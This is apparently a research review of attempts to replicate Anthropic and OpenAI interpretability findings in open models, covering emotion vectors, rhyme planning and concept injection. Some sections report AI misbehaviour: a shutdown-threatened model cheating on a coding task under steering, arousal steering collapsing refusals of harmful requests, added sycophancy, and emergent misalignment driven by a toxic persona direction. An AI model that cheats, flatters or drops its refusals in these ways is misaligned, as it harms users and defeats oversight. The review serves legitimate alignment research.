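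Van der Ben and colleagues found peak valence correlations of 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B, but these are the best values across all layers and both story collections. On the stories written by Apertus, Gemma's correlation peaked at layer 16, fell almost to zero by layer 18, and recovered only to about 0.2 in the final layers. If the team had tested only the layer at the relative depth Anthropic used, they would probably have reported a failure for Gemma on these stories. Arousal correlations reached at most 0.21 on Apertus's stories and 0.45 on Gemma's, whichever model read them.

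The results therefore confirm valence as a main axis in Gemma 2 27B. They support it only with qualifications in the two smaller models, because the result depends on the layer. Support for arousal is qualified in all three models.

### A direction for almost anything

These results are less impressive than the correlations make them seem. Subtracting the average activations of any two sets of texts gives a direction *v* along which the averages differ, unless they are identical. The sets might differ in emotion, but also in vocabulary or sentence length. Testing *v* on new texts of the same kind rules out a chance difference between the samples, but doesn't show which of the real differences *v* reflects.

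Vocabulary alone can explain part of these results. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a classifier that used only weighted word counts chose the right emotion out of ten for 54.6% of held-out texts, compared with 63.6% for the best probe of a model's activations. Hollowell repeated his analysis on Gemma's static token embeddings, the vectors assigned to tokens before any layer processes them. The correlation was already 0.48 for valence but only 0.18 for arousal, so the layers contribute much more to arousal. Anthropic's researchers did not find the emotion map surprising and treated it as a sanity check.

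Suppose a model has a 95% chance of passing this part if emotion directions influence its behaviour, and an 80% chance if it only represents what emotion words mean. These figures are invented. A pass would then multiply the odds on the behavioural claim by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, and a failure would multiply them by 0.05/0.20, or 0.25, so a failure is stronger evidence against the claim than a pass is for it.

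A failure has this weight only if the measurement works. Hollowell also ran Anthropic's 12 messages through Gemma, and the intended emotion didn't rank first for any of them. But he took his readings at the end of the user's message, while Anthropic took its readings just before the assistant's reply, where the vectors predict the tone of the reply better (r = 0.87 against 0.59). Some of his vectors also gave high readings on every message. After he corrected for this, the intended emotion was among the top 15 for all 12 messages. He chose the correction after seeing the failure, so he treats the result only as a clue, and neither version of the test shows whether Anthropic's finding holds in Gemma.

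Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, measured the gap between finding information and showing that a model uses it. They extracted eight emotion directions from two small Qwen2.5 models. Probes that saw only a text's position along those directions classified tweets as positive or negative with 88.7% accuracy in the smaller model and 90.7% in the larger. They then removed the directions from each activation *h* while the model did the classifying itself:

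*h*′ = *h* − β × (the part of *h* that lies along the emotion directions)

They set β for each text to make the change as large as the one from removing random directions. Removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points more than removing random ones in the smaller model, and by 1.1 points more in the larger. On sentences from film reviews, the extra loss was about 0.6 points in both models, which is within the noise. The models may be able to reach the same answer in other ways, so this doesn't show that the directions are unused. But the loss was much smaller than a probe accuracy near 90% would suggest.

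### Preferences on Llama 3.1 8B

Hong (2026) repeated the first part of Anthropic's study, including the preference experiments, on the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B. As *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* describes, he again used 171 emotions and 205,200 stories, and set numerical criteria for 11 results. The intended emotion came first for nine of the 12 messages, where guessing among the 12 vectors would get one right. The preference results were less straightforward:

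| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of a pleasant vector with preference | 0.71 ("blissful") | 0.70 ("content") |
| Correlation of "hostile" with preference | −0.74 | −0.71 |
| Average shift when steering with the pleasant vector | +212 points | −4.6 points |
| Average shift when steering with "hostile" | −303 points | +0.7 points |
| Correlation, over 35 vectors, between predicting and changing preference | 0.85 | −0.96 |

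The first two rows confirm that the vectors predict preferences in a second model, but this is a fairly easy test to pass. One of the activities in Anthropic's test was helping to defraud elderly people of their savings, and any measure of how unpleasant a description sounds would predict that an assistant dislikes it. A word-sentiment baseline would show how much the activations add, but Hong did not include one.

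Steering generally moved preference in the wrong direction. Pleasant emotions should raise it and unpleasant ones should lower it, but only three of the 35 vectors had the expected effect. Hong marks the correlation of −0.96 as a pass because his criterion required only a magnitude above 0.4, regardless of sign. Such a criterion can pass a result opposite to the original. Hong's result did fail a separate criterion for the sign.

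Hong attributes the reversal to Llama's safety training. He says pleasant steering makes Llama reject unsafe activities so much more strongly that the average over all steered activities falls. He attributes the small size of the shifts to Llama's narrower range of ratings, about 690 points against roughly 2,500 for Claude. But a range 3.6 times narrower would shrink a shift of 212 points to about 59, not to 4.6. The safety explanation is also hard to reconcile with Hong's pilot run on the same Llama model, which used 30 emotions and far fewer stories. In that run, all ten vectors he steered with had the expected sign.

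The choice of layers may matter more. Anthropic added each vector across a range of middle layers, while Hong added it only at layer 21, about two-thirds of the way through Llama. His intervention was therefore weaker, and perhaps too late in the network to affect the comparison between activities. He reports no steering with random directions, so it's unclear whether any vector of that length would cause a five-point shift. The verdict on steering preferences in Llama is "undiagnostic".

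### Steering with controls

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) designed a cleaner test of whether a pleasant or unpleasant direction influences choice. For each of seven open-weight models, they built one valence vector from passages about states such as contentment and dread. In a conversation, the model "visits" two zones with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, writes six short passages about each, and then chooses one of the zones.

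If the researchers steered the writing, the model could simply react to its own cheerful or gloomy words. In the main version, it therefore wrote all the passages without steering. Berg and Kaiser then had the model process the finished text again, and added the vector only during the turns about one zone. They switched it off before the choice, so the vector could act only through the model's cache, the stored results of earlier tokens that later tokens attend to. They defined the model's leaning towards the steered zone as

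*m* = log *p*(steered zone) − log *p*(other zone)

and subtracted the value of *m* for the same text without steering. More pleasant steering produced a stronger leaning towards the zone in five of the seven models. The effect was not robust in Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. Random directions of the same length had much smaller effects, centred near zero.

This is much stronger evidence than a probe result because the visible text was identical in every condition. It supports the general claim that valence directions influence choices in several model families, though the two exceptions qualify it. It doesn't test particular emotions such as desperation. The effect was about as large when the passages described another person's visit, so the vector seems to represent whether the zone is good or bad rather than how the model itself fared there.

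In checkpoints of OLMo-2-32B, the effect was nearly absent in the base model and appeared mainly during direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Hollowell's results on base Gemma fit Anthropic's view that emotion representations come from pretraining, but the link from those representations to choices may require later training. If so, a failed steering test on a base model would not contradict the claim about Claude.

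Sun and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models along axes for valence and arousal. At the greatest strength, increasing arousal cut refusals of harmful requests on one benchmark from 87% to 5%. Nine random controls had no systematic effect. Increasing arousal also made the models more sycophantic, which seems to conflict with the result on Claude, where the "calm" vector increased sycophancy. But the two interventions differ, because "calm" is pleasant as well as low in arousal, while Sun and colleagues held valence fixed.

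They also suggest that steering may simply make one set of words more likely, without involving anything like a functional emotion. Words typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "can't", have different positions on the two axes from words typical of agreement, such as "sure". This explanation would not account for Claude's cheating so easily, because the "desperate" vector increased cheating in transcripts that showed no visible sign of desperation.

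The controls matter partly because a language model usually judges the steered text. In *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), judges mislabelled text steered with a randomly chosen Llama feature as "confusion" in six of seven cases because the text was incoherent. Repeated runs matter too. *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026) steered an agent through hacking challenges, and the "calm" vector improved its score by 6.4 percentage points in the first run but by an average of only 2.1 over ten runs. The "desperate" vector improved the score by 2.0 points, although the two vectors point in broadly opposite directions (cosine −0.41).

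### Cheating and blackmail

The most widely discussed part of Anthropic's claim, that desperation leads to blackmail and cheating, has hardly been tested on open models. The post *Emotion steering moves cheat* tested Gemma-2-2B for cheating in a scenario where the model had failed a programming task seven times, faced shutdown if it failed again, and could fake a solution. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against text written with language models.

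In the first scenario, the model cheated in 26% of runs without steering. Adding a mixture of the "calm" and "confident" directions raised this to 44%, and subtracting the mixture lowered it to 4%. "Calm" reduced cheating in Claude but had no clear effect on its own here, so the increase may come from "confident". In a second scenario, the model cheated in 46% of runs without steering. Both adding and subtracting the mixture lowered this, to 8% and 0% respectively, which suggests that steering disrupted the model's behavior in general.

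Each figure is based on 50 runs, and two language-model judges agreed only moderately about which responses counted as cheating. The experiment is too weak to confirm or contradict anything about Claude. A better test would use the "desperate" vector itself and compare it with random vectors.

### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

Betley and colleagues had found that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after further training on insecure code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. To find the cause, OpenAI used an SAE to compare the model's activations before and after such training. The SAE had 2.1 million entries, according to a summary by Paper Notes.

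Entry 10 steered the original model most strongly towards misalignment. In the data used to train GPT-4o's base version, the texts that activated it most were quotations from morally questionable characters. In real chats, the jailbreak prompts that activated it most tried to give the assistant a different character. OpenAI also reported that a set of "misaligned persona" entries is more active in models that have become misaligned.

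Finding a persona direction is somewhat more demanding than finding an emotion direction, since nobody gave the SAE examples of toxic characters. But comparing two models always produces a ranking with some entry at the top, and people can usually name it afterwards. Choosing the entry with the largest steering effect also tends to exaggerate that effect, so a test on another model is valuable.

OpenAI later narrowed its own claim in the post *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*. Among the 1,000 features at the other end of the ranking, those that had weakened most, it found several that could make misaligned models behave well again when strengthened. The toxic persona is therefore only part of the mechanism behind emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, because other features also weaken.

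Arditi and colleagues looked for similar features in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. According to *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025), they did the work in May 2025, stopped when they learned of OpenAI's similar work, and published their initial results as a partial replication. They used OpenAI's general method but trained their SAEs on the assistant versions of the models, while OpenAI trained its SAE on the base version of GPT-4o. One of the project's Llama SAEs, hosted on Neuronpedia, has a sixteenth as many features as reported for GPT-4o.

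They found interpretable entries that became more active in the misaligned versions of both models. This supports the second part of OpenAI's claim, that persona features are more active in misaligned models. Encouragingly, they had started before they knew of OpenAI's result, so they weren't looking for a particular answer. If they had found no such entries, the smaller dictionary and the instability of SAEs across seeds would have been enough to explain their absence.

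For the third part, the better evidence comes from Drake and Eberstadt's *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026). They found a persona direction in a misaligned Qwen2.5-32B and added it to a model that shared only its pretraining with the first. In a comparison with a random control, the second model gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, so the direction can occasionally cause misbehaviour in a model that never saw the harmful training data. They also found that whether harmful training uses the direction depends on the training method. These results qualify OpenAI's causal claim on Qwen, because a persona direction can produce emergent misalignment, but emergent misalignment may also arise without it.

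## Rhyme planning: Claude 3.5 Haiku's result retested on open models

Claims about emotion and persona directions concern what a direction represents and what it does. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) makes a claim that also concerns timing. It reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing a rhyming couplet, often settles on candidates for the last word of the second line before starting that line. A model that produces one token at a time could instead improvise, writing the line freely and choosing a rhyme only when it reaches the last word, which is what the researchers had expected to find.

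### Anthropic's evidence

In the main example, Haiku followed "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Anthropic's team trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 30 million features on Haiku and used an attribution graph to trace the causes of "rabbit". Important parts of the circuit were at the newline between the two lines. Features for the sound of "it" fed features for "rabbit" and "habit", which were active only at the newline.

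The team also changed these entries in Haiku. They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added an entry for "green" from a different poem, one token position at a time. The last word of the couplet changed only when they did this at the newline. The "rabbit" entries also affected earlier words by promoting entries for comparisons, which led to "like". When the team suppressed the "rabbit" entries, Haiku wrote a line that built up to "habit" instead. The team also added "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. After "There once was a bot named Claude", it wrote "who tried to be helpful and green". "Green" doesn't rhyme with "Claude", so the intervention had replaced a planned word and not just a planned sound.

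The team found dictionary entries for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the dictionary missed those words or because Haiku doesn't always plan. One of their published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the scoring seems a little generous. They describe their case studies as proofs that a mechanism exists in certain contexts, and they don't estimate how common it is. The claim is therefore that Haiku sometimes plans its rhymes, and no result on another model can refute it. Whether language models in general plan rhymes, and whether they do so at the newline, are separate questions.

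### Four studies, four definitions

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning. (Ameisen also worked on the Haiku study.) First, the model must represent a later word, and that representation must cause it to produce the word, which the paper calls forward planning. Second, the same representation must cause the model to write earlier words that prepare for the later one, which the paper calls backward planning. For example, a model reading "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from producing "Austin" later. This would be forward planning only, since the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

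Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, use the same two terms, but mostly look for a planned rhyme family, such as all words ending in "-ight", rather than a planned word. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, do not require backward planning. They distinguish between a "planning-compatible representation", from which a probe can read the coming rhyme, and a "causally active planning site", where replacing the activations changes the rhyme. Éric Jacopin's *Planning or Improvisation?* takes its criteria directly from Anthropic's steering experiment.

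| Study | Open models | Conclusion about rhymes |
|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | Larger models often fix the sound early but seldom prepare the line for it |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, 1 to 32 billion | All of them plan, but the newline matters mainly in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B |
| Ma and Rui | 14 Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, 0.6 to 70 billion | The largest model of each family has the rhyme at the newline, but only Gemma 3 27B uses it there |
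| *Planning or Improvisation?* | Four models, 0.6 to 2.6 billion | No plan recovered at the newline |

Read quickly, the conclusions range from "every model plans" to "no plan found". Much of the disagreement is about what to call planning.

### Planning one word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen began with an easier task than poetry. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before writing "accountant". The Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters usually chose "an" when needed, while the two smallest models always chose "a". The smaller models could still produce the right answers. On a similar task, they wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog", with the right number but the wrong verb.

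Using transcoders, the researchers found entries for words such as "accountant" that were active before the article. Setting these entries to zero made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which often got the article wrong. To test whether the "accountant" entries simply made "an" more likely by association, the researchers froze all the other entries so that only this direct effect remained. The effects became much weaker, so the "accountant" entries worked largely through other entries that select the article. These results satisfy both of the researchers' conditions, though only over a distance of one word.

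The results for couplets were different. Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen3 32B write 985 first lines, to avoid poems that the models might have memorized, and the 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of them with an exact rhyme. The larger models shared a circuit that acts mostly near the end of the second line. There, features that mark an approaching line end cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line. The heads bring over features for the sound there, and these lead to the rhyme.

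The researchers tested for forward planning by suppressing the sound entries at the end of the first line and strengthening those for a different sound. With this steering, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. To test for backward planning, the researchers took the line written under steering and the line written without it, removed the last word of each, and had the steered model complete both. If the model had chosen its earlier words to set up the new rhyme, it should have produced that rhyme more often on the steered line, but it did about equally well on both. In the larger models, steering changed the earlier words more than random sampling does, but those changes didn't help the model produce the new rhyme.

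A few circuits contained shorter plans, such as an entry for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers strengthened such entries while models continued children's stories, the models sometimes produced a whole fitting phrase, but even the 14-billion-parameter model did so in only about 10% of cases.

### Steering 23 models without a dictionary

Maar and colleagues wanted a method cheap enough to run on many models. For two rhyme families, they averaged the activations at one token over 85 first lines per family, and steered with

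*v* = 1.5 × (average for "-ight" lines − average for "-ing" lines)

They added the steering vector *v* at either the last word of the first line or the newline. Gemma 2 9B normally followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With steering, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models, which is part of why Maar and colleagues call implicit planning universal. By itself this is weak evidence of planning, because the second line has to rhyme with that word. Steering the representation of "wing" toward "light" is much like changing the word in the prompt, so a model that chose its rhyme only at the end of the second line would also rhyme with "light".

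Their regeneration test is more informative. They took each second line without the first, removed its last word and had the model fill it in. If the model had written towards a rhyme, the remaining words should make that rhyme more likely. In every model, the original rhyme family came back more often than chance, and lines written under steering scored close to normal lines. Topic may explain some of this. A first line that ends in "night" may lead to a second line about darkness, which makes "light" more likely without any plan. Averaging over 85 lines should reduce this problem for the steered lines, though words that rhyme with "night" may still have related meanings.

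This positive result and Hanna and Ameisen's negative one would both fit models that start preparing a rhyme only a few words before the end of the line. Regeneration detects any trace of the rhyme in the line, even one as short as "in the" before "night". Hanna and Ameisen looked for an extra benefit to a model already being steered towards the rhyme, which is harder to show.

Anthropic changed a specific word by injecting "green", but steering specific words worked less well in the open models. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer between "night" and "light" at the newline, they could change the probability of the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. They suggest that planning for specific words may emerge in larger models.

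### Present at the newline, but rarely used there

Ma and Rui trained probes to predict the rhyme word from the activations at a single token. In the largest model of each family, the probes predicted clearly better from the newline than from the first word of the second line. In Gemma 3, this gap rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. The rhyme came about eight tokens after the newline on average, and in ordinary text a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

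So larger models do carry information about the rhyme at the newline. But an attention head that copies the previous word would put it there whether or not anything used it later. Ma and Rui therefore also used activation patching. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in the rhyme word, for example "fright" and "fear", replaced the activations at one token with those from the other prompt, and counted how often the completion rhymed with the other word. These are some of the rates with all layers patched at once:

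| Model | Patched at the rhyme word | Patched at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Gemma 3 27B was the only model in which patching the newline redirected more than 7% of completions. When Ma and Rui patched it one layer at a time, patching worked at the rhyme word in the early layers and at the newline from around layer 30 of 62. They traced this shift to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Changing only what these heads carried from the rhyme word to the newline redirected 57% of completions, compared with 63% for the best single-layer patch of the whole newline.

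These rates come from five pairs of prompts, so 67% is a rough figure, but sampling error can't plausibly explain a gap that large. A separate experiment with steering vectors also found the handoff in Gemma 3 27B, and no effect at the newline in Qwen3 32B or Llama 3.1 70B. Hanna and Ameisen found a similar gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses in another task. In some models, a probe could predict fairly well which animal the model was about to introduce into a story, but patching the token the probe had read made the model introduce the other story's animal less than 10% of the time.

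Ma and Rui's results contradict the claim that all capable language models keep a planned rhyme at the newline, because the same patch did move the rhyme in Qwen and Llama when they applied it to the rhyme word. The newline result holds with a qualification for Gemma 3 27B and, on Maar and colleagues' evidence, for Gemma 2 9B. Gemma 3 27B still planned its rhymes well when Maar and colleagues blocked attention to the newline alone or the rhyme word alone. Only blocking both did serious damage. Haiku might have a similar backup. Anthropic's sweep could not have revealed a second route based on sound, because it used entries for planned words, which were active only on the newline.

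### Seven combinations of model and transcoder

None of these three studies used a CLT, the tool behind the original result. (Jacopin writes that Hanna and Ameisen reproduced rhyme planning with CLTs, but they used transcoders that cover one layer each, and found little backward planning.) *Planning or Improvisation?*, which Jacopin wrote for a workshop track on reproducibility and published in September 2026, comes closest to Anthropic's steering experiment. It breaks the claim into three parts:

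- **Single position:** the intervention works at one token and nowhere else.
- **Newline site:** that token is the newline before the line.
- **Plan at the newline:** entries for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line.

An intervention that works at a single position doesn't show that the model planned the rhyme. If that position is the last token before the rhyme, the intervention may only be raising the probability of a word the model was about to output anyway. The other two parts distinguish planning from improvisation.

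Jacopin tested seven "cells", each a combination of a model, a CLT and a rhyme, using four small models with public CLTs. Anthropic had found entries by tracing back from a finished rhyme, but no tool could do this for these CLTs on consumer hardware, so Jacopin searched for entries whose output vectors point at rhyming words. This method favours entries that make the model say a word immediately, and could miss entries that represent a word for later use.

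One of his poems ends "She wandered in the dark about, / And found a hidden passage", with the last word missing. He suppressed the entries for the natural rhyme ("out"), added one for a different word ("around"), and repeated this at every token and at eight strengths. He classified the effect by the probability the added word reached: behavioural at 0.1 or more, marginal from 0.001 to 0.1, and "logit-only" below that, meaning it is measurable but would not show up in the text.

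| Model | CLT | Natural rhyme | Probability before | Best probability | Ratio | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | mntss, 426,000 entries | -out | 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.48 | 9,974,880 | Behavioural |
| Llama 3.2 1B | mntss, 524,000 entries | -ee | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.85 | 806,260 | Behavioural |
| Qwen3 0.6B | BlueLightAI, 16,000 per layer | -ation | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.009 | 33,860 | Marginal |
| Qwen3 0.6B | BlueLightAI, 20,000 per layer | -teen | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 157 | Logit-only |
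| Qwen3 1.7B | BlueLightAI, 20,000 per layer | -teen | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 16.4 | Logit-only |
| Qwen3 0.6B | BlueLightAI, 20,000 per layer | -ation | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.4 | Logit-only |
| Qwen3 1.7B | BlueLightAI, 20,000 per layer | -ation | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.8 | Logit-only |

In six cells the effect peaked at the final token of the prompt, and in the other it peaked one token earlier. Jacopin also re-analysed 444 pairings of a poem with an added entry. In 247 of them, the effect at the best position was more than ten times the typical level for that poem, and that position was always the final token. The effect at a newline never exceeded 3.3 times the typical level in any of the 444 pairings.

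He concludes that the single position generalizes. It does, but this was nearly guaranteed, because even random directions had their effects at the final token, though these were much weaker. A model that improvised its rhymes would also respond most to an intervention just before the rhyme, so this part of the result doesn't distinguish planning from improvising.

He then looked for a plan at the newline by measuring what share of the active entries point towards the coming rhyme. If the models were planning, this share should be higher at the newline than in the middle of a line. It was lower in four cells and only slightly higher in the other three (0.76% against 0.69% in the largest case). He measured this on one poem per cell.

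The entries Jacopin suppressed were not active at the final token in any cell, so suppressing them there only subtracted their vectors. He therefore never tested removing an active plan, which was half of Anthropic's intervention. He had earlier believed some of these entries were active because his code read the activations from the wrong point in the network. When he read them from the right point, they were exactly zero.

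### Why the ratios range from 4 to 10 million

Jacopin argues that the size of the effect depends more on the transcoder than on the model. An entry raises a word more when its output vector is longer and points more directly at that word, and two CLTs for the same model can differ in both. The clearest evidence is that two CLTs for Qwen3 0.6B gave ratios of 33,860 and 5.4 on the same poem rhyme, with the same rule for choosing the added entry. The broader pattern is harder to interpret because only Gemma and Llama had mntss CLTs and only Qwen had BlueLightAI ones, so the model family changed along with the source of the CLT.

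The choice of entry mattered just as much. In the 33,860 cell, Jacopin had first added the entry that best matched a whole rhyme group, which raised the probability of the target word, "myself", by a factor of only 3.5. He got 33,860 by switching to the entry that pointed most directly at "myself". Language models convert scores into probabilities with an exponential function, so as long as a word remains unlikely,

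ratio ≈ *e*^Δ

where Δ is how far the word's score rises relative to the alternatives. A ratio of 3.5 corresponds to a rise of about 1.3 points, and 33,860 to about 10.4. An eightfold difference in the push thus becomes a nearly ten-thousandfold difference in the ratio. Even then, "myself" reached a probability of only 0.009.

It would be hard to know in advance which entry to use. In the "-teen" cells, the entry for a whole group did about three times better than the entry for one word. A researcher who had only the BlueLightAI CLTs with 20,000 entries per layer might have reported that steering barely works, while one with only Gemma and its mntss CLT might have called the effect dramatic.

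Steering strength can also be hard to compare between models when the method doesn't use a dictionary. Jacopin repeated Maar and colleagues' steering on three models and found that the difference vector had a length of 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B and 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B. Multiplying both vectors by 1.5 may therefore steer the two models with very different strength. But activations also differ in size between models, so the raw lengths exaggerate the difference if Gemma's activations are larger.

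### Letting the models write the whole line

A model has nothing left to plan when the prompt stops just before the poem's last word, so in a second experiment Jacopin ended the prompt at the newline after the third line, steered there, and let the model write the fourth line. He collected 8,640 lines in 36 runs, with and without steering. The table compares the full intervention with no steering. The last column gives the smallest share of redirected lines that would have stood out clearly from the unsteered ones.

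| Model and CLT | Added word | Lines that open with it | Lines in its rhyme group, steered | Lines in its rhyme group, unsteered | Smallest detectable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 426,000 entries | around | 703 of 720 | 38 of 720 | 21 of 720 | 6.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 2.5 million entries | can | 366 of 720 | 0 of 720 | 0 of 720 | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | that | 470 of 540 | 4 of 540 | 0 of 540 | 1.7% |
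| Qwen3 0.6B | myself | 1 of 180 | 2 of 180 | 0 of 180 | 5.0% |

A typical steered line was "Around the town, she went about." The added word appeared at the start of the line, but the line still ended in the poem's own rhyme. Even the increase from 21 to 38 is misleading, because a line that opens with "around" may also end with it. Among lines that don't contain "around", 17 unsteered lines ended in its rhyme group and no steered lines did. Jacopin thought of this recount after seeing the data, but he also found no clear redirection in any cell using the criterion he had fixed beforehand.

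The test could easily have detected an effect as large as the 70% in Haiku, so these particular entries do not have the effect at the newline that Anthropic's had. But they are not much like Anthropic's entries. Jacopin selected them for making the model output a word immediately, and they did. "Around", "that" and "can" are also ordinary ways to start a line, unlike "rabbit". A model that does plan its rhymes might respond to these entries in the same way. In the Qwen cell, "myself" appeared in only one of the 180 steered lines. That intervention was too weak to produce its word even immediately, so its failure to change the rhyme is very weak evidence against planning.

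### Patching the newline

To avoid choosing entries, Jacopin also used activation patching, which needs no transcoder. He wrote pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line. He then copied Gemma 2 2B's activations at the newline, in every layer, from one poem to the other and let the model write the fourth line. Of 1,260 lines, 11 ended in the other poem's rhyme, compared with 4 of 1,260 without patching (*p* = 0.12). The test could have detected a rate of 1.4%.

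The copied activations at the newline differed between the two poems, with a cosine similarity as low as 0.925, so they carried some information about the word before the newline. That information didn't affect which rhyme the model produced. This agrees with Ma and Rui's results for every model they tested except Gemma 3 27B.

Without patching, Gemma 2 2B ended only 28% of lines in the poem's own rhyme, so even a complete transfer might have redirected only that share, though this is still twenty times the smallest rate the test could detect. A bigger weakness is that Jacopin reports no patch at the rhyme word itself, which would have shown that his set-up can change a rhyme. It probably can, since that patch worked 37% of the time in Ma and Rui's test of the smaller Gemma 3 1B. Jacopin left out Llama 3.2 1B because it rhymed on at most 8% of such poems.

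### Scale, hidden plans or improvisation

Jacopin considers three explanations for finding no plan at the newline. His models may be too small, they may have plans that his tools cannot detect, or they may improvise.

Size seems to matter. Jacopin estimates that Haiku is a hundred to a thousand times larger than his models, and in Gemma 3, the newline had no causal role at 12 billion parameters but a large one at 27 billion. Size can't be the whole explanation, however, because Llama 3.1 70B doesn't use the newline and Gemma 2 9B does. Something else about the Gemma models, perhaps their training or architecture, must contribute, but nobody has identified it. Jacopin found a larger steering effect in Qwen3 0.6B than in Qwen3 1.7B. This doesn't clarify the role of size, because all of the effects he compared were tiny and depended on the CLT.

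It is reasonable to worry that any search through a dictionary might miss a plan. In their review of circuit tracing on open models, Lindsey and colleagues write that the mechanisms found in small models are often less "exciting" than Haiku's, and that the graphs often contain too much unexplained error for researchers to trace the important circuits. They found cross-layer transcoders better than single-layer ones, but not dramatically so, which makes it unlikely that Hanna and Ameisen missed long-range planning only because of their choice of transcoder.

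A CLT can make even a known mechanism look different. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* studies GPT-2 small with a CLT of about 590,000 entries, using prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should continue with a number above 11. Earlier work had found neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. Goodfire found relevant entries, but the most influential one promoted large numbers regardless of the starting year, so it would favour 62 even after 90. Another worked only for starting years from 6 to 14. Goodfire had picked the entries using a single prompt, which may explain part of the difference. If a CLT can split up a simple comparison like this, it could also spread a planned word over entries that nobody would recognize as a plan.

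Jacopin's patching test makes a hidden plan less likely for Gemma 2 2B, since copying all the activations at the newline would also copy any plan stored there, whatever its form. The test doesn't rule out a plan that the model also stores elsewhere. The original rhyme word was still in the prompt, and the model may have relied on it. But the original rhyme word was also still in the prompt when Ma and Rui patched Gemma 3 27B, and two-thirds of completions followed the patched newline anyway.

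Improvisation is the simplest explanation, and Jacopin infers it from not finding anything else. Hanna and Ameisen's circuit supports it more directly, at least for Qwen3, because the rhyme sound enters that circuit near the end of the line. Pure improvisation is probably too strong a claim, given phrases like "in the night" and the results of the regeneration test. A model that writes most of the line freely and prepares its rhyme over the last few words would fit nearly all of the evidence from the models that do not use the newline.

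An earlier version of Jacopin's paper presented improvisation as a finding. Reviewers objected, and he now writes that the newline site and the plan were "not recovered" and calls nothing "refuted". This wording is right for the claim about Haiku, because a search in such small models might well fail even if Haiku plans. The patching result justifies "contradicted" for the much narrower claim that Gemma 2 2B chooses its rhymes at the newline, if one accepts Ma and Rui's results as evidence that such patches work.

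Jacopin had also described his earlier position sweeps, which peaked at the final token, as replicating Anthropic's figure. He now says he reproduced the figure's shape but not its mechanism. He proposes looking next for the smallest model that shows the whole result, including entries for planned words at the newline. Gemma 2 9B would be a sensible place to start because Maar and colleagues could steer its rhymes from the newline. They also found a sparse-autoencoder entry for "-ight" rhymes that is active on the newline after the first line of a couplet but not after the second, when the couplet is complete.

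## Injected concepts: Claude's self-detection retested on open models

Unlike the claims about emotions and rhymes, which describe what researchers found inside a model, another claim from Anthropic concerns what a model can report about itself. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can sometimes notice and name a concept that a researcher has added to their activations. Lindsey calls this "functional introspective awareness" and does not address whether Claude has subjective experience.

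Retests on open models have led to very different conclusions. Two retests of the same model, Llama 3.1 405B, differ on whether it can detect injected concepts at all.

### The experiment

Lindsey made vectors for 50 words. For "bread", he recorded Claude's activations just before its reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for 100 other words. In the main experiment, he told Claude in the prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half the trials. He then asked whether Claude detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. On injection trials, he added a word's vector to the residual stream at one layer, from the line break before the question to the end of Claude's reply.

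When injected with a vector for text in capital letters, Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. Usually, though, it did not detect injected concepts. With a vector for "ocean", it once replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." At high injection strengths, it often wrote garbled text.

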